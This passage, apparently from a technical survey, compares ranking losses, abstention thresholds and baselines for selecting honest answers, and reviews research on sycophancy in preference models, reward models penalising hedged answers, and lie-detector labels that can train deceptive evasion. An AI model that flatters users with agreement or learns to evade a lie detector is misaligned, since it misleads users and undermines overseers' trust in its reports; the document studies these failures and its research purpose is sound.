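A grading rule also determines how sure a ranker should be before it prefers an answer. Let q be the ranker's estimate of the chance that its best answer is correct. If a correct answer earns 3 and a wrong one 0, the expected grade of that answer is 3q. A ranker that maximises the expected grade abstains when 3q is less than the grade for abstaining. In general, it abstains when

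q < (abstention grade − wrong grade) / (correct grade − wrong grade)

The threshold is 2/3 if abstaining earns 2 and 1/3 if it earns 1. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, call this comparison Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper.

The question with two correct samples out of ten counts as known under the 10% cut-off, so abstaining gets a grade of 1. An answer picked at random has an expected grade of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the rule still favours abstaining. To prefer an answer, the ranker must recognise correct answers well enough to raise q from 1/5 to more than 1/3, which means more than doubling the odds, from 1:4 to above 1:2.

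The 10% cut-off doesn't affect when a ranker abstains if the ranker is given only the share of correct samples. It abstains on every question where that share is below 1/3, whether or not the question counts as known. Only a cut-off above 1/3 would change this. With a cut-off of 50%, for example, the ranker would abstain on questions with shares up to 50%.

In practice, the ranker may be unable to determine which side of the cut-off a question is on. If it gives the question a 50% chance of being unknown, the expected grade for abstaining is 1.5 and the threshold is 1/2.

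The honest head doesn't learn expected grades, so its thresholds are different. Suppose a set has one answer and one abstention, and the head fits its loss as well as its information allows. The pairwise loss uses only the order of the grades, so the head puts the abstention first when q is below 1/2, whatever the grades are. With the listwise loss, the threshold is about 0.62 when abstaining earns a grade of 2 and 0.38 when it earns 1. At q = 0.2, the head would put the abstention first in every case.

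Training a language model directly on such rewards can have a more drastic effect. Bottman and Oblomkov used reinforcement learning to train a small model on grade-school maths problems. When the model answered, it was right 70% of the time. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty. By Chow's rule, abstaining scores higher on average than answering once the penalty exceeds 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

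In both runs with a penalty of roughly 9, the model ended up answering at most 3% of the test problems, although it could originally solve most of them. In the only run with a penalty of roughly 3, it kept answering, contrary to the simple rule. The researchers' explanation is that accuracy can rise during training and make answering worthwhile again. A ranker that chooses among finished answers can't benefit this way, because its candidates don't improve.

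### When no candidate abstains

If every set of sampled answers includes a fixed "I don't know", the ranker never has to choose among only wrong answers. An answer reaches the user only if it outscores "I don't know", which gives the ranker a minimum standard that training on comparisons doesn't otherwise provide. For a head that reads hidden states, this standard can vary by question, because the hidden state at the end of "I don't know" also depends on the question.

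Whether this helps depends on which answers the abstention displaces. Suppose a ranker picks a correct answer for 40 of 100 questions. After the change, "I don't know" outscores 45 of its 60 wrong picks and 10 of its 40 correct ones, so the user gets 30 correct answers, 15 wrong ones and 55 abstentions. If a correct answer is graded 3, an abstention 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average grade rises from 1.20 to 1.45. Each lost correct answer lowers the total by 2 points and each avoided error raises it by 1, so the change helps only if it removes more than two errors for every correct answer it loses.

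The fixed "I don't know" reply should also be in the training sets. A set of four wrong answers adds nothing to the pairwise loss, but adding this reply creates four useful pairs. The head could then learn to rank an abstention above a wrong answer, even on questions where the model never sampled a correct one.

Adding "I don't know" to the samples would probably do little for the Pythia reward model, which seems to have ranked other answers above abstentions that were already there. The fine-tuned model abstained on about 310 questions, and ten samples would probably include an abstention for most of these, but the reward model chose an abstention only about 110 times. Another "I don't know" would not correct a tendency to score abstentions too low or help the reward model distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

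If the system abstains on an answerable question that it would have got wrong, precision rises and recall stays the same, so the paper's F1 score rises. The labels, however, trained the reward model to answer whenever a question was answerable.

### Adding knowledge to the reward in FAITH

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines correctness with the model's knowledge in a different way. It samples six answers per question and counts the question as known if at least one is correct. It also measures semantic entropy, which is zero if all the answers have the same meaning, and treats this consistency as honesty. A model that wrongly answered "Yangon" all six times would therefore count as honest but lacking the knowledge.

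They justify six samples by pointing out that a model with a 50% chance of being right would rarely fail six times in a row (0.5⁶, or about 1.6%). Six failures are therefore good evidence that the chance is below 50%, but one success is weak evidence that it is high. A model with a 10% chance of being right would still succeed at least once in six samples 47% of the time, and at least once in twelve samples 72% of the time. Whether a model counts as knowing an answer therefore depends partly on how many samples are taken.

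The two measures give four knowledge states, and the reward for an answer is

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + (a value of +2, +1, −1 or −2 for the knowledge state)

The state is a property of the question, so the second term is the same for every answer to it. The term cancels out when a ranker compares two candidates, and a correct answer scores exactly 1 more than a wrong one. The formula also gives no separate credit for abstaining, so "I don't know" ties with a wrong answer even on an unknown question. By Chow's rule, the threshold for abstaining is then zero, and an answer is worth giving if it has any chance of being correct.

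The grades from Xie and colleagues avoid this problem because the value of an abstention depends on whether the question is known. In FAITH, the state can affect the choice of answer mainly through the prompt, which describes it in words. A separate model predicts the state for new questions.

Experiments by Dong and colleagues are consistent with this. They compared their method with UAlign, an earlier method that puts numerical measures of uncertainty in the prompt and rewards only correctness. Precision here is the share of known questions answered correctly. With fine-tuning alone, describing the state in words gave higher precision than UAlign, by 2.1 points for Llama3-8B and 6.2 for Mistral-7B.

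The evidence for the combined reward is mixed. For Llama, reinforcement learning with it raised average precision by 1.5 points, compared with 0.5 for UAlign's simpler reward. For Mistral, the combined reward added 0.6 points and the simpler one added about 4.2. The two methods also started from different fine-tuned models, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the knowledge term.

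## Comparing ranking losses and what rankers read

The pairwise and listwise losses handle ties, grade sizes and large candidate sets differently, but this matters to a user only if it changes which answer comes first. Researchers have compared six losses on personalised writing, a task unrelated to honesty, by training a ranker much like the honest head with each one.

### One ranker trained with six losses

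Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, tried to pick the candidate closest to what a particular person would have written. Their nine datasets cover headlines, research paper titles, tweets, long answers to questions, and explanations of why a product or place suits a customer. For each prompt, the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received information about the person and wrote 64 candidates. The ranker has three layers and about 2.8 million weights. It reads the model's hidden states at the last token of the task, of the person's profile and of the candidate.

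Each candidate's label is its ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words the candidate shares, in the same order, with the person's own text. Such labels can reward dishonest answers. If that text were "The capital is Naypyidaw", then "The capital is Yangon" would match three of the four words and score 0.75, while "Naypyidaw" alone would score 0.4 and "I am not sure" would score 0. The experiment can therefore show how losses compare, but not how well a ranker recognises honest answers.

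Squared error is a pointwise loss. Bradley-Terry and RankNet use the same pairwise formula as the honest head, but Bradley-Terry applies it to a sample of pairs and RankNet applies it to all of them. The honest head's listwise loss is modelled on ListNet, the softmax loss of Cao and colleagues.

ListMLE, from the paper by Xia and colleagues, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The best candidate should win against the whole set, the second best against those that remain, and so on:

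ListMLE loss = −Σₖ log [ exp(s₍ₖ₎) / (exp(s₍ₖ₎) + exp(s₍ₖ₊₁₎) + … + exp(s₍ₙ₎)) ]

Here s₍ₖ₎ is the score of the candidate that belongs in place k. The four Myanmar candidates have early scores of 0 for "Naypyidaw", 1 for "I am not sure", 2 for "Yangon" and 0 for "Mandalay". "Naypyidaw" has a share of 0.08 among all four, "I am not sure" has 0.24 among the remaining three, and "Yangon" has 0.88 among the last two. The loss is 2.49 + 1.41 + 0.13 = 4.03. "Yangon" and "Mandalay" are equally wrong, but the loss would be 6.03 with "Mandalay" in third place. ListMLE needs a complete order, so this version suits finely graded labels better than honesty values, which leave many ties.

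LambdaRank, which Burges describes, multiplies RankNet's gradient for each pair by how much the quality of the whole ranking would change if the two candidates swapped places. The usual measure of quality is NDCG, in which a candidate of grade v at rank r contributes (2^v − 1) / log₂(1 + r). The sum of these contributions is divided by the sum for the best possible order, so mistakes at the top lower the score most.

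Suppose the current order is "Yangon", "I am not sure", "Naypyidaw", "Mandalay". Swapping "Naypyidaw" with "Yangon" would change NDCG by 0.46, while swapping "I am not sure" with "Mandalay" would change it by only 0.03. RankNet's gradients for these pairs have magnitudes of 0.88 and 0.27, a ratio of about 3 to 1. LambdaRank's are 0.40 and 0.007, or about 57 to 1. LambdaRank should therefore suit a system that shows only one answer, since most of its gradient comes from pairs that affect the top place.

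The results, on a scale of 0 to 100 with the best in bold, don't bear this out:

| Dataset | Squared error | Bradley-Terry | RankNet | ListNet | ListMLE | LambdaRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | **15.91** | 15.45 | 15.49 | 15.06 | 15.51 | 14.83 |
| Paper titles | 39.62 | 39.80 | **39.81** | 39.36 | 39.67 | 39.49 |
| Tweets | 41.20 | 41.22 | 41.16 | 40.85 | **41.35** | 40.21 |
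| Arts questions | 15.47 | **15.58** | 15.57 | 15.02 | 15.57 | 15.31 |
| Lifestyle questions | 14.88 | **14.92** | 14.91 | 14.82 | **14.92** | 14.65 |
| Society questions | 14.95 | 15.12 | 15.15 | 15.26 | **15.27** | 15.26 |
| Amazon | 26.50 | 26.64 | 26.63 | **26.75** | 26.70 | 26.61 |
| Yelp | 19.20 | 19.28 | **19.31** | 19.23 | 19.30 | 19.19 |
| Google | 16.86 | **16.94** | 16.91 | 16.91 | 16.91 | 16.87 |

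LambdaRank is never the best and comes last on four datasets. Each of the other losses is best, or tied for best, on at least one. The gap between the best and worst loss ranges from 0.08 points on Google to 1.14 on tweets. Ma and colleagues conclude that their method works because it reuses hidden states and trains on many candidates, and that the choice of loss matters little.

The Amazon results support this, since the ranker beat the best general-purpose reward model by 4.8 points, while the choice of loss changed the ranker's score by at most 0.25. The loss mattered more for headlines. Compared with a single sampled headline, which scored about 14.4, the ranker trained with squared error gained about 1.5 points and the one trained with LambdaRank only about 0.4. On tweets, the gap between the best and worst losses was slightly larger than the ranker's one-point lead over the best reward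 model.

The table isn't enough to rank the better losses against each other, because each result comes from a single training run and the three sets of long answers have only 77 to 108 test prompts each.

Squared error's good results also don't contradict the case against regression on honesty values, because Ma and colleagues rescaled the labels within each candidate set to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This removes differences in difficulty between prompts before training. With honesty values, it would give a set of one abstention and three wrong answers the same targets whether the abstention had a grade of 1 or 2. The ranker would no longer have to infer whether the question was known, a requirement that was one of the main objections to plain regression.

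### Listwise training in the honest head and Language Ranker

Xie and colleagues trained the honest head with both a pairwise and a listwise loss. The table shows how much higher the final honesty score was with the listwise one:

| Listwise minus pairwise | PopQA | SQuAD | Non-AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.85 | +1.05 | +0.77 |
| Gemma | +0.84 | +1.17 | +1.18 |
| Mistral | +0.46 | +0.64 | −0.40 |

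The listwise loss wins seven of the nine comparisons, with an average lead of 0.54 points across all nine. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the loss directly optimising the full ranking, but chance is also a plausible explanation. If the two losses were equally good and the results independent, the listwise loss would win at least seven of nine comparisons about 9% of the time. The results aren't even independent, because the three models answered the same questions.

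These scores, like those in the comparison of depths, measure the head only indirectly, so its accuracy could differ by more or less than the scores do.

The two losses may still affect abstention differently. In six of the nine comparisons, the model trained with the listwise head abstained on fewer known questions. This would be expected if the head had learned from the size of the grades, which the pairwise loss ignores.

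A pairwise loss can take the size of the grades into account too. Lei and Liang (2026), in *Generate-then-Rank*, train a model to turn household instructions into formal goals for a planning program. For each pair, they use

loss = log(1 + exp(s_worse − s_better + 0.1 × quality gap))

so the penalty is larger when a much better candidate has only a small lead. With honesty values, the gap between a correct answer and an abstention would be 2 on a known question and 1 on an unknown one. A pairwise head could then also learn from the distinction between known and unknown questions.

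In the personalised-writing experiment, pairwise training did better overall than the kind of listwise loss the honest head uses. RankNet (pairwise) beat ListNet (listwise) on six datasets, lost on two and tied on one. Neither experiment gives a good reason to expect the same loss to do best on a new task.

*Language Ranker* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared listwise with pointwise ranking on mathematics, programming and function calling, where the model must call software tools with the right arguments. Its rankers have fewer than half a million weights and read hidden states from about 60% of the way up the language model. The pointwise version scores each answer separately. The listwise version passes ten candidates through a shared transformer block, so each candidate's score can depend on the others. When the honest head is choosing an answer, its score for one candidate can't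 depend on the others.

| Accuracy (%), listwise / pointwise | Mathematics | Programming | Function calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 46.3 / 45.8 | 54.5 / 55.1 | 32.6 / 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.8 / 75.2 | 63.2 / 62.7 | 71.0 / 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.1 / 81.3 | 74.2 / 74.6 | 72.8 / 72.4 |

The listwise ranker leads in five cases and the pointwise ranker in four. The gap exceeds 0.6 points only for Llama on function calling, where it is 2.2 points, or 11 of 500 test problems. The rankers differ in both structure and loss, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

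Changing the ranker's input had a larger effect than most of these gaps. When Zhang and colleagues removed the hidden state of the instruction, accuracy on mathematics with Llama fell by 2.1 points for the listwise ranker and 1.7 for the pointwise one.

### When training on differences provably helps

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, give conditions under which comparing answers to the same question leads to better choices. They assume that the true reward has two parts:

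reward(question, answer) = f(question, answer) + b(question)

The ranker must be able to represent f exactly, but b can be anything. Since b is the same for every answer to a question, it doesn't affect which answer is best. The data contain several independently sampled answers per question, each with a numerical reward, and any noise in the rewards is bounded and averages to zero.

Their pointwise method is ordinary regression on the rewards. Their pairwise method is regression on the differences between rewards, whereas RankNet and the honest head use a logistic loss. In the earlier regression example, head A, which picked the abstention, had a lower squared error than head B, which picked the correct answer. Regression on differences reverses this, with a total error over the six pairs of zero for head B and about 10 for head A. Adding a constant to all the scores in a set changes neither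 this error nor which answer is selected.

For a finite collection of possible rankers, and leaving out constant factors, the researchers prove these limits on the error that matters for choosing:

pointwise error ≤ 2ε + [(F² + F·R)/Q + σ²/N] · log(M/δ)

pairwise error ≤ [F²/Q + (F·R + σ²)/N] · log(M/δ)

Q is the number of questions, N is the total number of answers, and M is the number of possible rankers. F is the largest score any of these rankers can give, R is the largest possible reward, σ² is the noise, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. The term ε measures how badly the best available ranker fits the full reward, including b. More data doesn't reduce ε, but pairwise training removes it.

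Pairwise training also divides the F·R term by N instead of Q. With 2,000 questions and ten answers to each, the term is ten times smaller. These are upper limits, so a method with a larger one doesn't necessarily do worse. But Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which the pointwise method fails and the pairwise one succeeds.

For linear rankers, neither method is always better. Taking differences removes the error caused by b, but it can make the estimate noisier, depending on how the features of answers to the same question differ. If b is small or the ranker can represent it well, regression on the full rewards may be better.

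The reward in *FAITH* fits the central assumption almost exactly, with its value for the knowledge state as b. Honesty values do not fit it, because whether the model knows the answer changes only the grade of an abstention, and no single number per question can reproduce that. The theorem therefore offers little support for training the honest head on pairs.

The result helps explain why the losses in the personalised-writing experiment gave such similar results. Rescaling the labels within each set had already removed b from the squared-error targets, which took away the main theoretical advantage of pairwise training.

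Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, found a clearer advantage for pairwise training in a simulation. They trained two identical networks on the same matched pairs of correct and incorrect reasoning steps, one with a pointwise loss and one with the Bradley-Terry loss. When the two steps' scores were close, the Bradley-Terry network was much better at telling which step was correct. The test measured accuracy on pairs, which the Bradley-Terry loss directly trains, so it doesn't show how often that network would rank the best of many candidates first.

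### A selector that saw only length and format

Researchers used probes to choose among samples before *Inside-Out*. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues had a probe select from 30 answers to each question. They argued that a model can encode the right answer and still consistently generate a wrong one.

However, a probe that picks well may be responding to something much simpler than knowledge, such as whether an answer is complete. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) checked for this with a second selector that had no access to hidden states.

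The language model was Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times per token. It answered artificial logic questions, each asking whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some facts and rules. The model wrote four answers per question and had to end each with its choice on a separate line. The probe was a linear classifier that used the hidden states from the prompt and the complete answer. The other selector used only the answer's length, a ratio of lengths, whether the answer had a final line, and whether it reached the token limit.

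Only questions with both correct and incorrect answers can separate good selectors from bad ones, and 39 test questions had both. For many of these, at least one answer had no readable choice and was counted as incorrect. Kirin therefore built a second pool by resampling until each question had four readable answers, without checking whether they were correct. In this pool, 32 test questions had both correct and incorrect answers.

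| Correct picks | As sampled (39 questions) | All answers readable (32 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, expected | 23.0 | 20.7 |
| Length and format only | 35 | 24 |
| Hidden-state probe | 34 | 27 |

In the first pool, the probe did far better than random choice (p = 0.00002), but the simple selector used as a control did just as well. The probe's result is therefore not strong evidence that it identified the correct answer from the hidden states. Of the 39 sets, 34 contained an unreadable answer, and in 26 of those, avoiding it guaranteed a correct pick.

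Given the control, 34 correct picks out of 39 is no evidence that the probe used anything beyond format. The control doesn't prove that the probe relied on format, though, because two selectors can reach the same total using different clues.

The second pool removes this shortcut, and the probe still beats random choice (p = 0.009), so missing answers can't explain all of the probe's success. Its lead over the simple selector is three questions, or 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6 to 25. Reliably detecting a true lead of 9 points would probably require a test about three times as large.

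Even a clear lead would not show that the probe had found anything a careful reader of the text would miss. Kirin tested this on the same kind of logic questions, using only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and leaving out answers that had already stated a conclusion. Given one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, a probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A simple classifier based on words and letter sequences did so in 75%. In most pairs, the wrong answer went on to state its conclusion sooner than the correct one, and both methods did better on those pairs.

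Errors in the test can also give a ranker a shortcut. In earlier work on the same model, Kirin split the data at random, so examples derived from one item could end up in both the training and test sets. Another scorer was trained on pairs of candidates in random order, but the preferred candidate always came first in the test, so a bias towards the first position inflated its result. Splitting the data by question and scoring each pair in both orders removed these problems.

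### Baselines for a ranker of honest answers

A ranker for honesty should beat random choice from the same candidates, since some sets are easy. In Kirin's first pool, random choice would have been right on 59% of the questions. Comparing only with greedy decoding can make a ranker look better or worse than it is, depending on how much worse the samples are than the greedy answer.

A ranker should also beat selecting the answer the model itself gives the highest likelihood. This baseline can use either total likelihood or average likelihood per token. Total likelihood penalises long answers because it multiplies token probabilities. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.5 has a total likelihood of 0.25, while a ten-token answer with probabilities of 0.8 has only 0.11, even though its average per token is higher. Lei and Liang use the per-token version to select answers.

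In *Language Ranker*, beam search plays a similar role. Llama's first sample was right on 25.1% of the mathematics problems, beam search on 40.3% and the listwise ranker on 46.3%. The ranker therefore improved on the first sample by 21 points, but beam search improved on it by 15 without any training. Some of the remaining 6 points could come from format, because an answer the grading program couldn't extract counted as wrong.

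The next test is to compare the ranker with majority voting, since agreement among samples is often a good sign of correctness. Lei and Liang delete duplicate answers before ranking so that repetition gives a candidate no advantage. This tests the ranker more cleanly, but the voting baseline should still use the repeat counts, which are useful information.

Length and the detection of hedging phrases matter especially for honesty, because an abstention is so easy to recognise. Suppose a model produces two candidate sets. For a question it knows, it gives "Naypyidaw" twice, "Yangon" once and "I am not sure" once, with honesty values of 3, 3, 0 and 1. For a question it doesn't know, it gives three different wrong names and "I am not sure", with values of 0, 0, 0 and 2. Simple rules then earn these average grades:

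| Rule | Known question | Unknown question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.75 | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| Choose the phrase "I am not sure" | 1 | 2 | 1.50 |
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | 3 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Majority vote, or "I am not sure" if no two answers agree | 3 | 2 | 2.50 |
| Oracle selection | 3 | 2 | 2.50 |

If the wrong names are short, "I am not sure" would be the longest candidate in both sets, so choosing the longest answer would do exactly as well as detecting the phrase. The combined rule matches the oracle without using any hidden states. Real questions are harder because models often agree on a wrong answer, but an honest head that couldn't beat this rule would have little use.

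Length won't be a strong baseline everywhere. On a collection of candidate answers from five subjects, Kirin found that picking the longest gave a best answer 26% of the time and picking the shortest 23%, both below the 28% expected by chance.

The honest head is mainly compared with prompting, ordinary fine-tuning and DPO. None of these chooses among the head's own candidates by agreement, length or wording. The closest comparison to that is the run with β = 0, which chose pseudo-labels by likelihood alone. This run gives some evidence that the head adds something beyond likelihood, but whether it adds anything beyond a detector of hedging phrases is unknown. Such a detector could do well on PopQA, since Llama lacked the answers to most of the questions.

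Swapping part of a ranker's input can show whether the ranker uses it. When Ma and colleagues gave their ranker another user's profile in the three recommendation datasets, the quality of its picks changed by at most 0.08 points on the 0 to 100 scale, so it hardly used the profile when choosing. They suggest that the candidates already reflected the user, because the language model was given the profile when it wrote them.

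A similar test would suit the honest head. Researchers could place the same "I am not sure" after hundreds of questions, some of which the model can answer correctly and some of which it can't, and compare the head's score for that phrase with its score for the model's most probable answer. If the head has learned to tell the two kinds of question apart, the abstention should score higher than the answer much more often on questions the model can't answer. If it scores higher about equally often on both kinds, the head is probably responding to the phrase itself.

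## Rankers trained on mistaken judgments

Xie and colleagues could grade candidates because every labelled question had a reference answer. Most requests to a language model have no reference answer, so developers ask people or other models which of two answers is better, and train a preference model on those choices. The preference model learns to score answers highly for whatever the judges preferred, whether or not they preferred honesty.

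### Persuasive agreement and the Claude 2 preference model

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is a well-documented example. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in people's choices between answers. They took 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public collection of such choices, and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed the chance that people preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. People were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

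The researchers then set agreement directly against truth. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that Georgia produces the most peaches of any US state (California does). They sorted these into eight levels of difficulty by asking Claude 2, then Anthropic's latest assistant, how likely each claim was to be true. In every test, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. The reply came in three forms:

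- A bare correction was one short sentence written by the researchers, such as "I don't think that's right."
- A helpful correction was a paragraph refuting the claim, written by a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful.
- A sycophantic answer was a paragraph supporting the claim. The same model wrote 4,096 of these under instructions to be persuasive, and a preference model picked the best.

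The paper describes no such selection for the corrections, so the sycophantic answers had an advantage. The advantage was partly deliberate, since the researchers wanted to imitate a highly capable but sycophantic model.

The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the helpful correction above the sycophantic answer, but at the hardest level it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

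These two figures probably reflect different weaknesses. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the 95%. But that comparison is between a polished paragraph and a single sentence, and a ranker that favoured detail would make the same choices. The 45% comes from a fairer comparison, but on only the 33 misconceptions that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, where the preference model may have been unable to identify the right answer. The figure also has a standard error of about 9 points, and the researchers warn that some of their "misconceptions" may be true.

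Five crowd workers also compared each sycophantic answer with its paired helpful correction. They could not look anything up, and the mistaken belief was a user's rather than their own, so the agreeable answer did not flatter them. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

Adding workers to a majority vote helps only where most of them are already right. If each worker independently picks the correction 60% of the time, a majority of five picks it 68% of the time, but if each picks it 40% of the time, the majority picks it only 32% of the time.

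### Best-of-N selection from a sycophantic model

Sharma and colleagues next instructed the model to argue for the misconception and used the Claude 2 preference model to select from up to 4,096 of its answers. Claude 2 judged whether each answer refuted the misconception, and some did despite the instructions.

Selection with the preference model made the answers more truthful on average across all the misconceptions, but the improvement was limited at the hardest level. With 4,096 candidates, the selected answer was still sycophantic for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions, compared with about 25% for oracle selection. The candidates therefore included a truthful answer for about three quarters of these misconceptions, and the preference model chose one in only about a third of those cases. As in *Inside-Out*, the judge's occasional errors may somewhat inflate the oracle's share of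 truthful answers.

The researchers also tried prompting the preference model to favour truth. Before each conversation, they inserted a short exchange in which the user asks for a factual check regardless of what the user believes, and the assistant agrees. The prompted model selected truthful answers somewhat more often than the unprompted one, though oracle selection gave a much larger improvement. Both versions had the same weights, so the unprompted model had some information about truth that it did not use by default.

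A biased ranker can still improve on a model's unselected answers. In a separate test, the same preference model chose among up to 32 answers from the helpful-only model, which had no instructions to mislead. It consistently chose more sycophantic answers than the truth-prompted version did. But as the number of answers to choose from rose, the selected answers were less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested, or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The preference model had learned to reward both truth and agreement, and the balance depended on the task.

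### What people reward in newer preference data

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is not always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement by having a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply endorsed it. The model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched human labels on about 92% of the test examples.

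The researchers applied this to hh-rlhf and two newer collections. Chatbot Arena records votes by users of a public website on replies to their own prompts, and Community Alignment records choices by annotators in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one:

| Percentage points | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
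|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In hh-rlhf, the preference for agreement is stronger when the user's factual claim is valid, so part of the effect that Sharma and colleagues found in the same data may come from users being right. Chatbot Arena is the exception, with voters favouring agreement most strongly on moral and interpersonal claims that the judge considered invalid. Each cell covers more than 100 comparisons, so its standard error is below 10 points. The +23.4 is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the other two figures in that row could be.

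A ranker can learn to reward agreement too much even from examples where agreement is appropriate. If users are right in most training examples, a ranker that can't check their claims will do well by rewarding agreement, but it will make mistakes whenever a user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend checking the balance of valid and invalid claims in the data before training on it.

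### How biased choices become biased scores

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when labellers' choices lead a preference model to favour agreement. With the pairwise loss, unlimited data and a flexible enough ranker, the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds of the labellers' choice:

score of a − score of b = log [ P(a chosen over b) / P(b chosen over a) ]

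Suppose labellers choose a correction over an agreeable answer 90% of the time. The correction then leads by log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, in log-odds. If a fault in the labelling tool reverses 20% of the choices at random, the correction wins 74% of the recorded comparisons and still ranks first, though its lead shrinks to 1.05. If the labellers themselves prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time, the correction trails by 0.41, and more labels only make the estimate of that deficit more precise. As with pseudo-labels, averaging tends to remove random errors but not systematic ones.

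When there are many possible answers of each kind, the average log-odds over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer determines which kind scores higher on average. The kind that scores higher can differ from the kind that wins more often. Suppose nine of ten corrections lose to agreeing answers 60% of the time, but the tenth is so clear that labellers choose it 99% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of all comparisons, yet corrections score about 0.09 higher on average. The clear correction has the highest score of any answer, so a ranker would choose it if it were among the candidates.

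Shapira and colleagues conjecture that judges favour agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because people may reward answers that match their own mistakes. The Chatbot Arena result for invalid moral claims fits this conjecture. Across all comparisons, however, the preference for agreement was slightly stronger in hh-rlhf, where paid workers judged as if they had written the requests. The collections also differ in their prompts and models, so comparing them can't show whether the conjecture is true.

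*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on the effect of a superficial cue. Researchers added the words "Yes, you are right." to a share of the training responses, for example 40%, which made the phrase a strong but unreliable sign of quality. The standard pairwise method generally had the lowest accuracy of those compared on ordinary responses, particularly when many training responses contained the phrase.

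### Current reward models

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Because the researchers asked for both kinds of answer, many of the questions had far more endorsing answers than a model would ordinarily produce.

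As N rose, best-of-N selection picked sycophantic answers more often on prompts where those answers had the higher average score, and less often on the other prompts. The researchers sorted the prompts into these two groups using one model's answers and ran the selection on another model's, so the result doesn't depend on a single set of candidates.

A bias against uncertainty may matter as much as sycophancy for a ranker of honest answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a standard test. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. All five models significantly preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged ones, the opposite of what a good ranker should do. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average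 of 22.6%.

The honesty value is higher for "I am not sure" than for a confident error. Results from Fein and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose reward model would often score the confident error higher, although they tested hedged answers, not abstentions.

They could largely correct the bias without retraining. They subtracted the average hidden state of plain answers from that of hedged ones, scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction p, and removed that direction from each new hidden state h:

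corrected h = h − (p · h) p

After this change, the reward models preferred unhedged answers when they had ranked the unhedged versions correctly and hedged answers when they had not, which is the pattern a ranker for honesty needs. Sycophancy was harder to correct this way, which suggests that no single direction in the hidden state represents it well.

Replacing human judges with a model that follows written principles does not necessarily solve the problem. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's model Gemma chose between answers using Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. The researchers fitted a reward model that scores answers on named qualities and adds up the weighted scores. The reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The weight was visible, though, and the paper suggests preventing such weights from becoming positive.

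### Labels from a lie detector

Labellers can also reward a false answer because they don't notice it is false. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a possible remedy in which a lie detector helps produce the labels. Their dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicts the background. In one example, an internal log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children. When the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

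The detector is a probe on a language model's hidden states, trained on the 5% of examples that have true labels. Cundy and Gleave simulate a scenario in which an inexpensive labeller prefers the deceptive answer unless the detector flags it, in which case a more careful labeller reviews it. They therefore give the highest reward, 2, to an undetected lie, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a detected lie.

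The rewards determine how often the label favours the lie:

P(lie chosen) = exp(reward of lie) / [exp(reward of lie) + exp(reward of truth)]

For an undetected lie this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%, as the paper states. For a detected lie it is 0.37 / (0.37 + 2.72), or 12%, but the paper gives about 5%. Getting 5% requires a reward gap of 3, which is the gap between detected and undetected lies. The researchers may have compared the wrong pair when writing up the figure, or used a different reward in the experiment.

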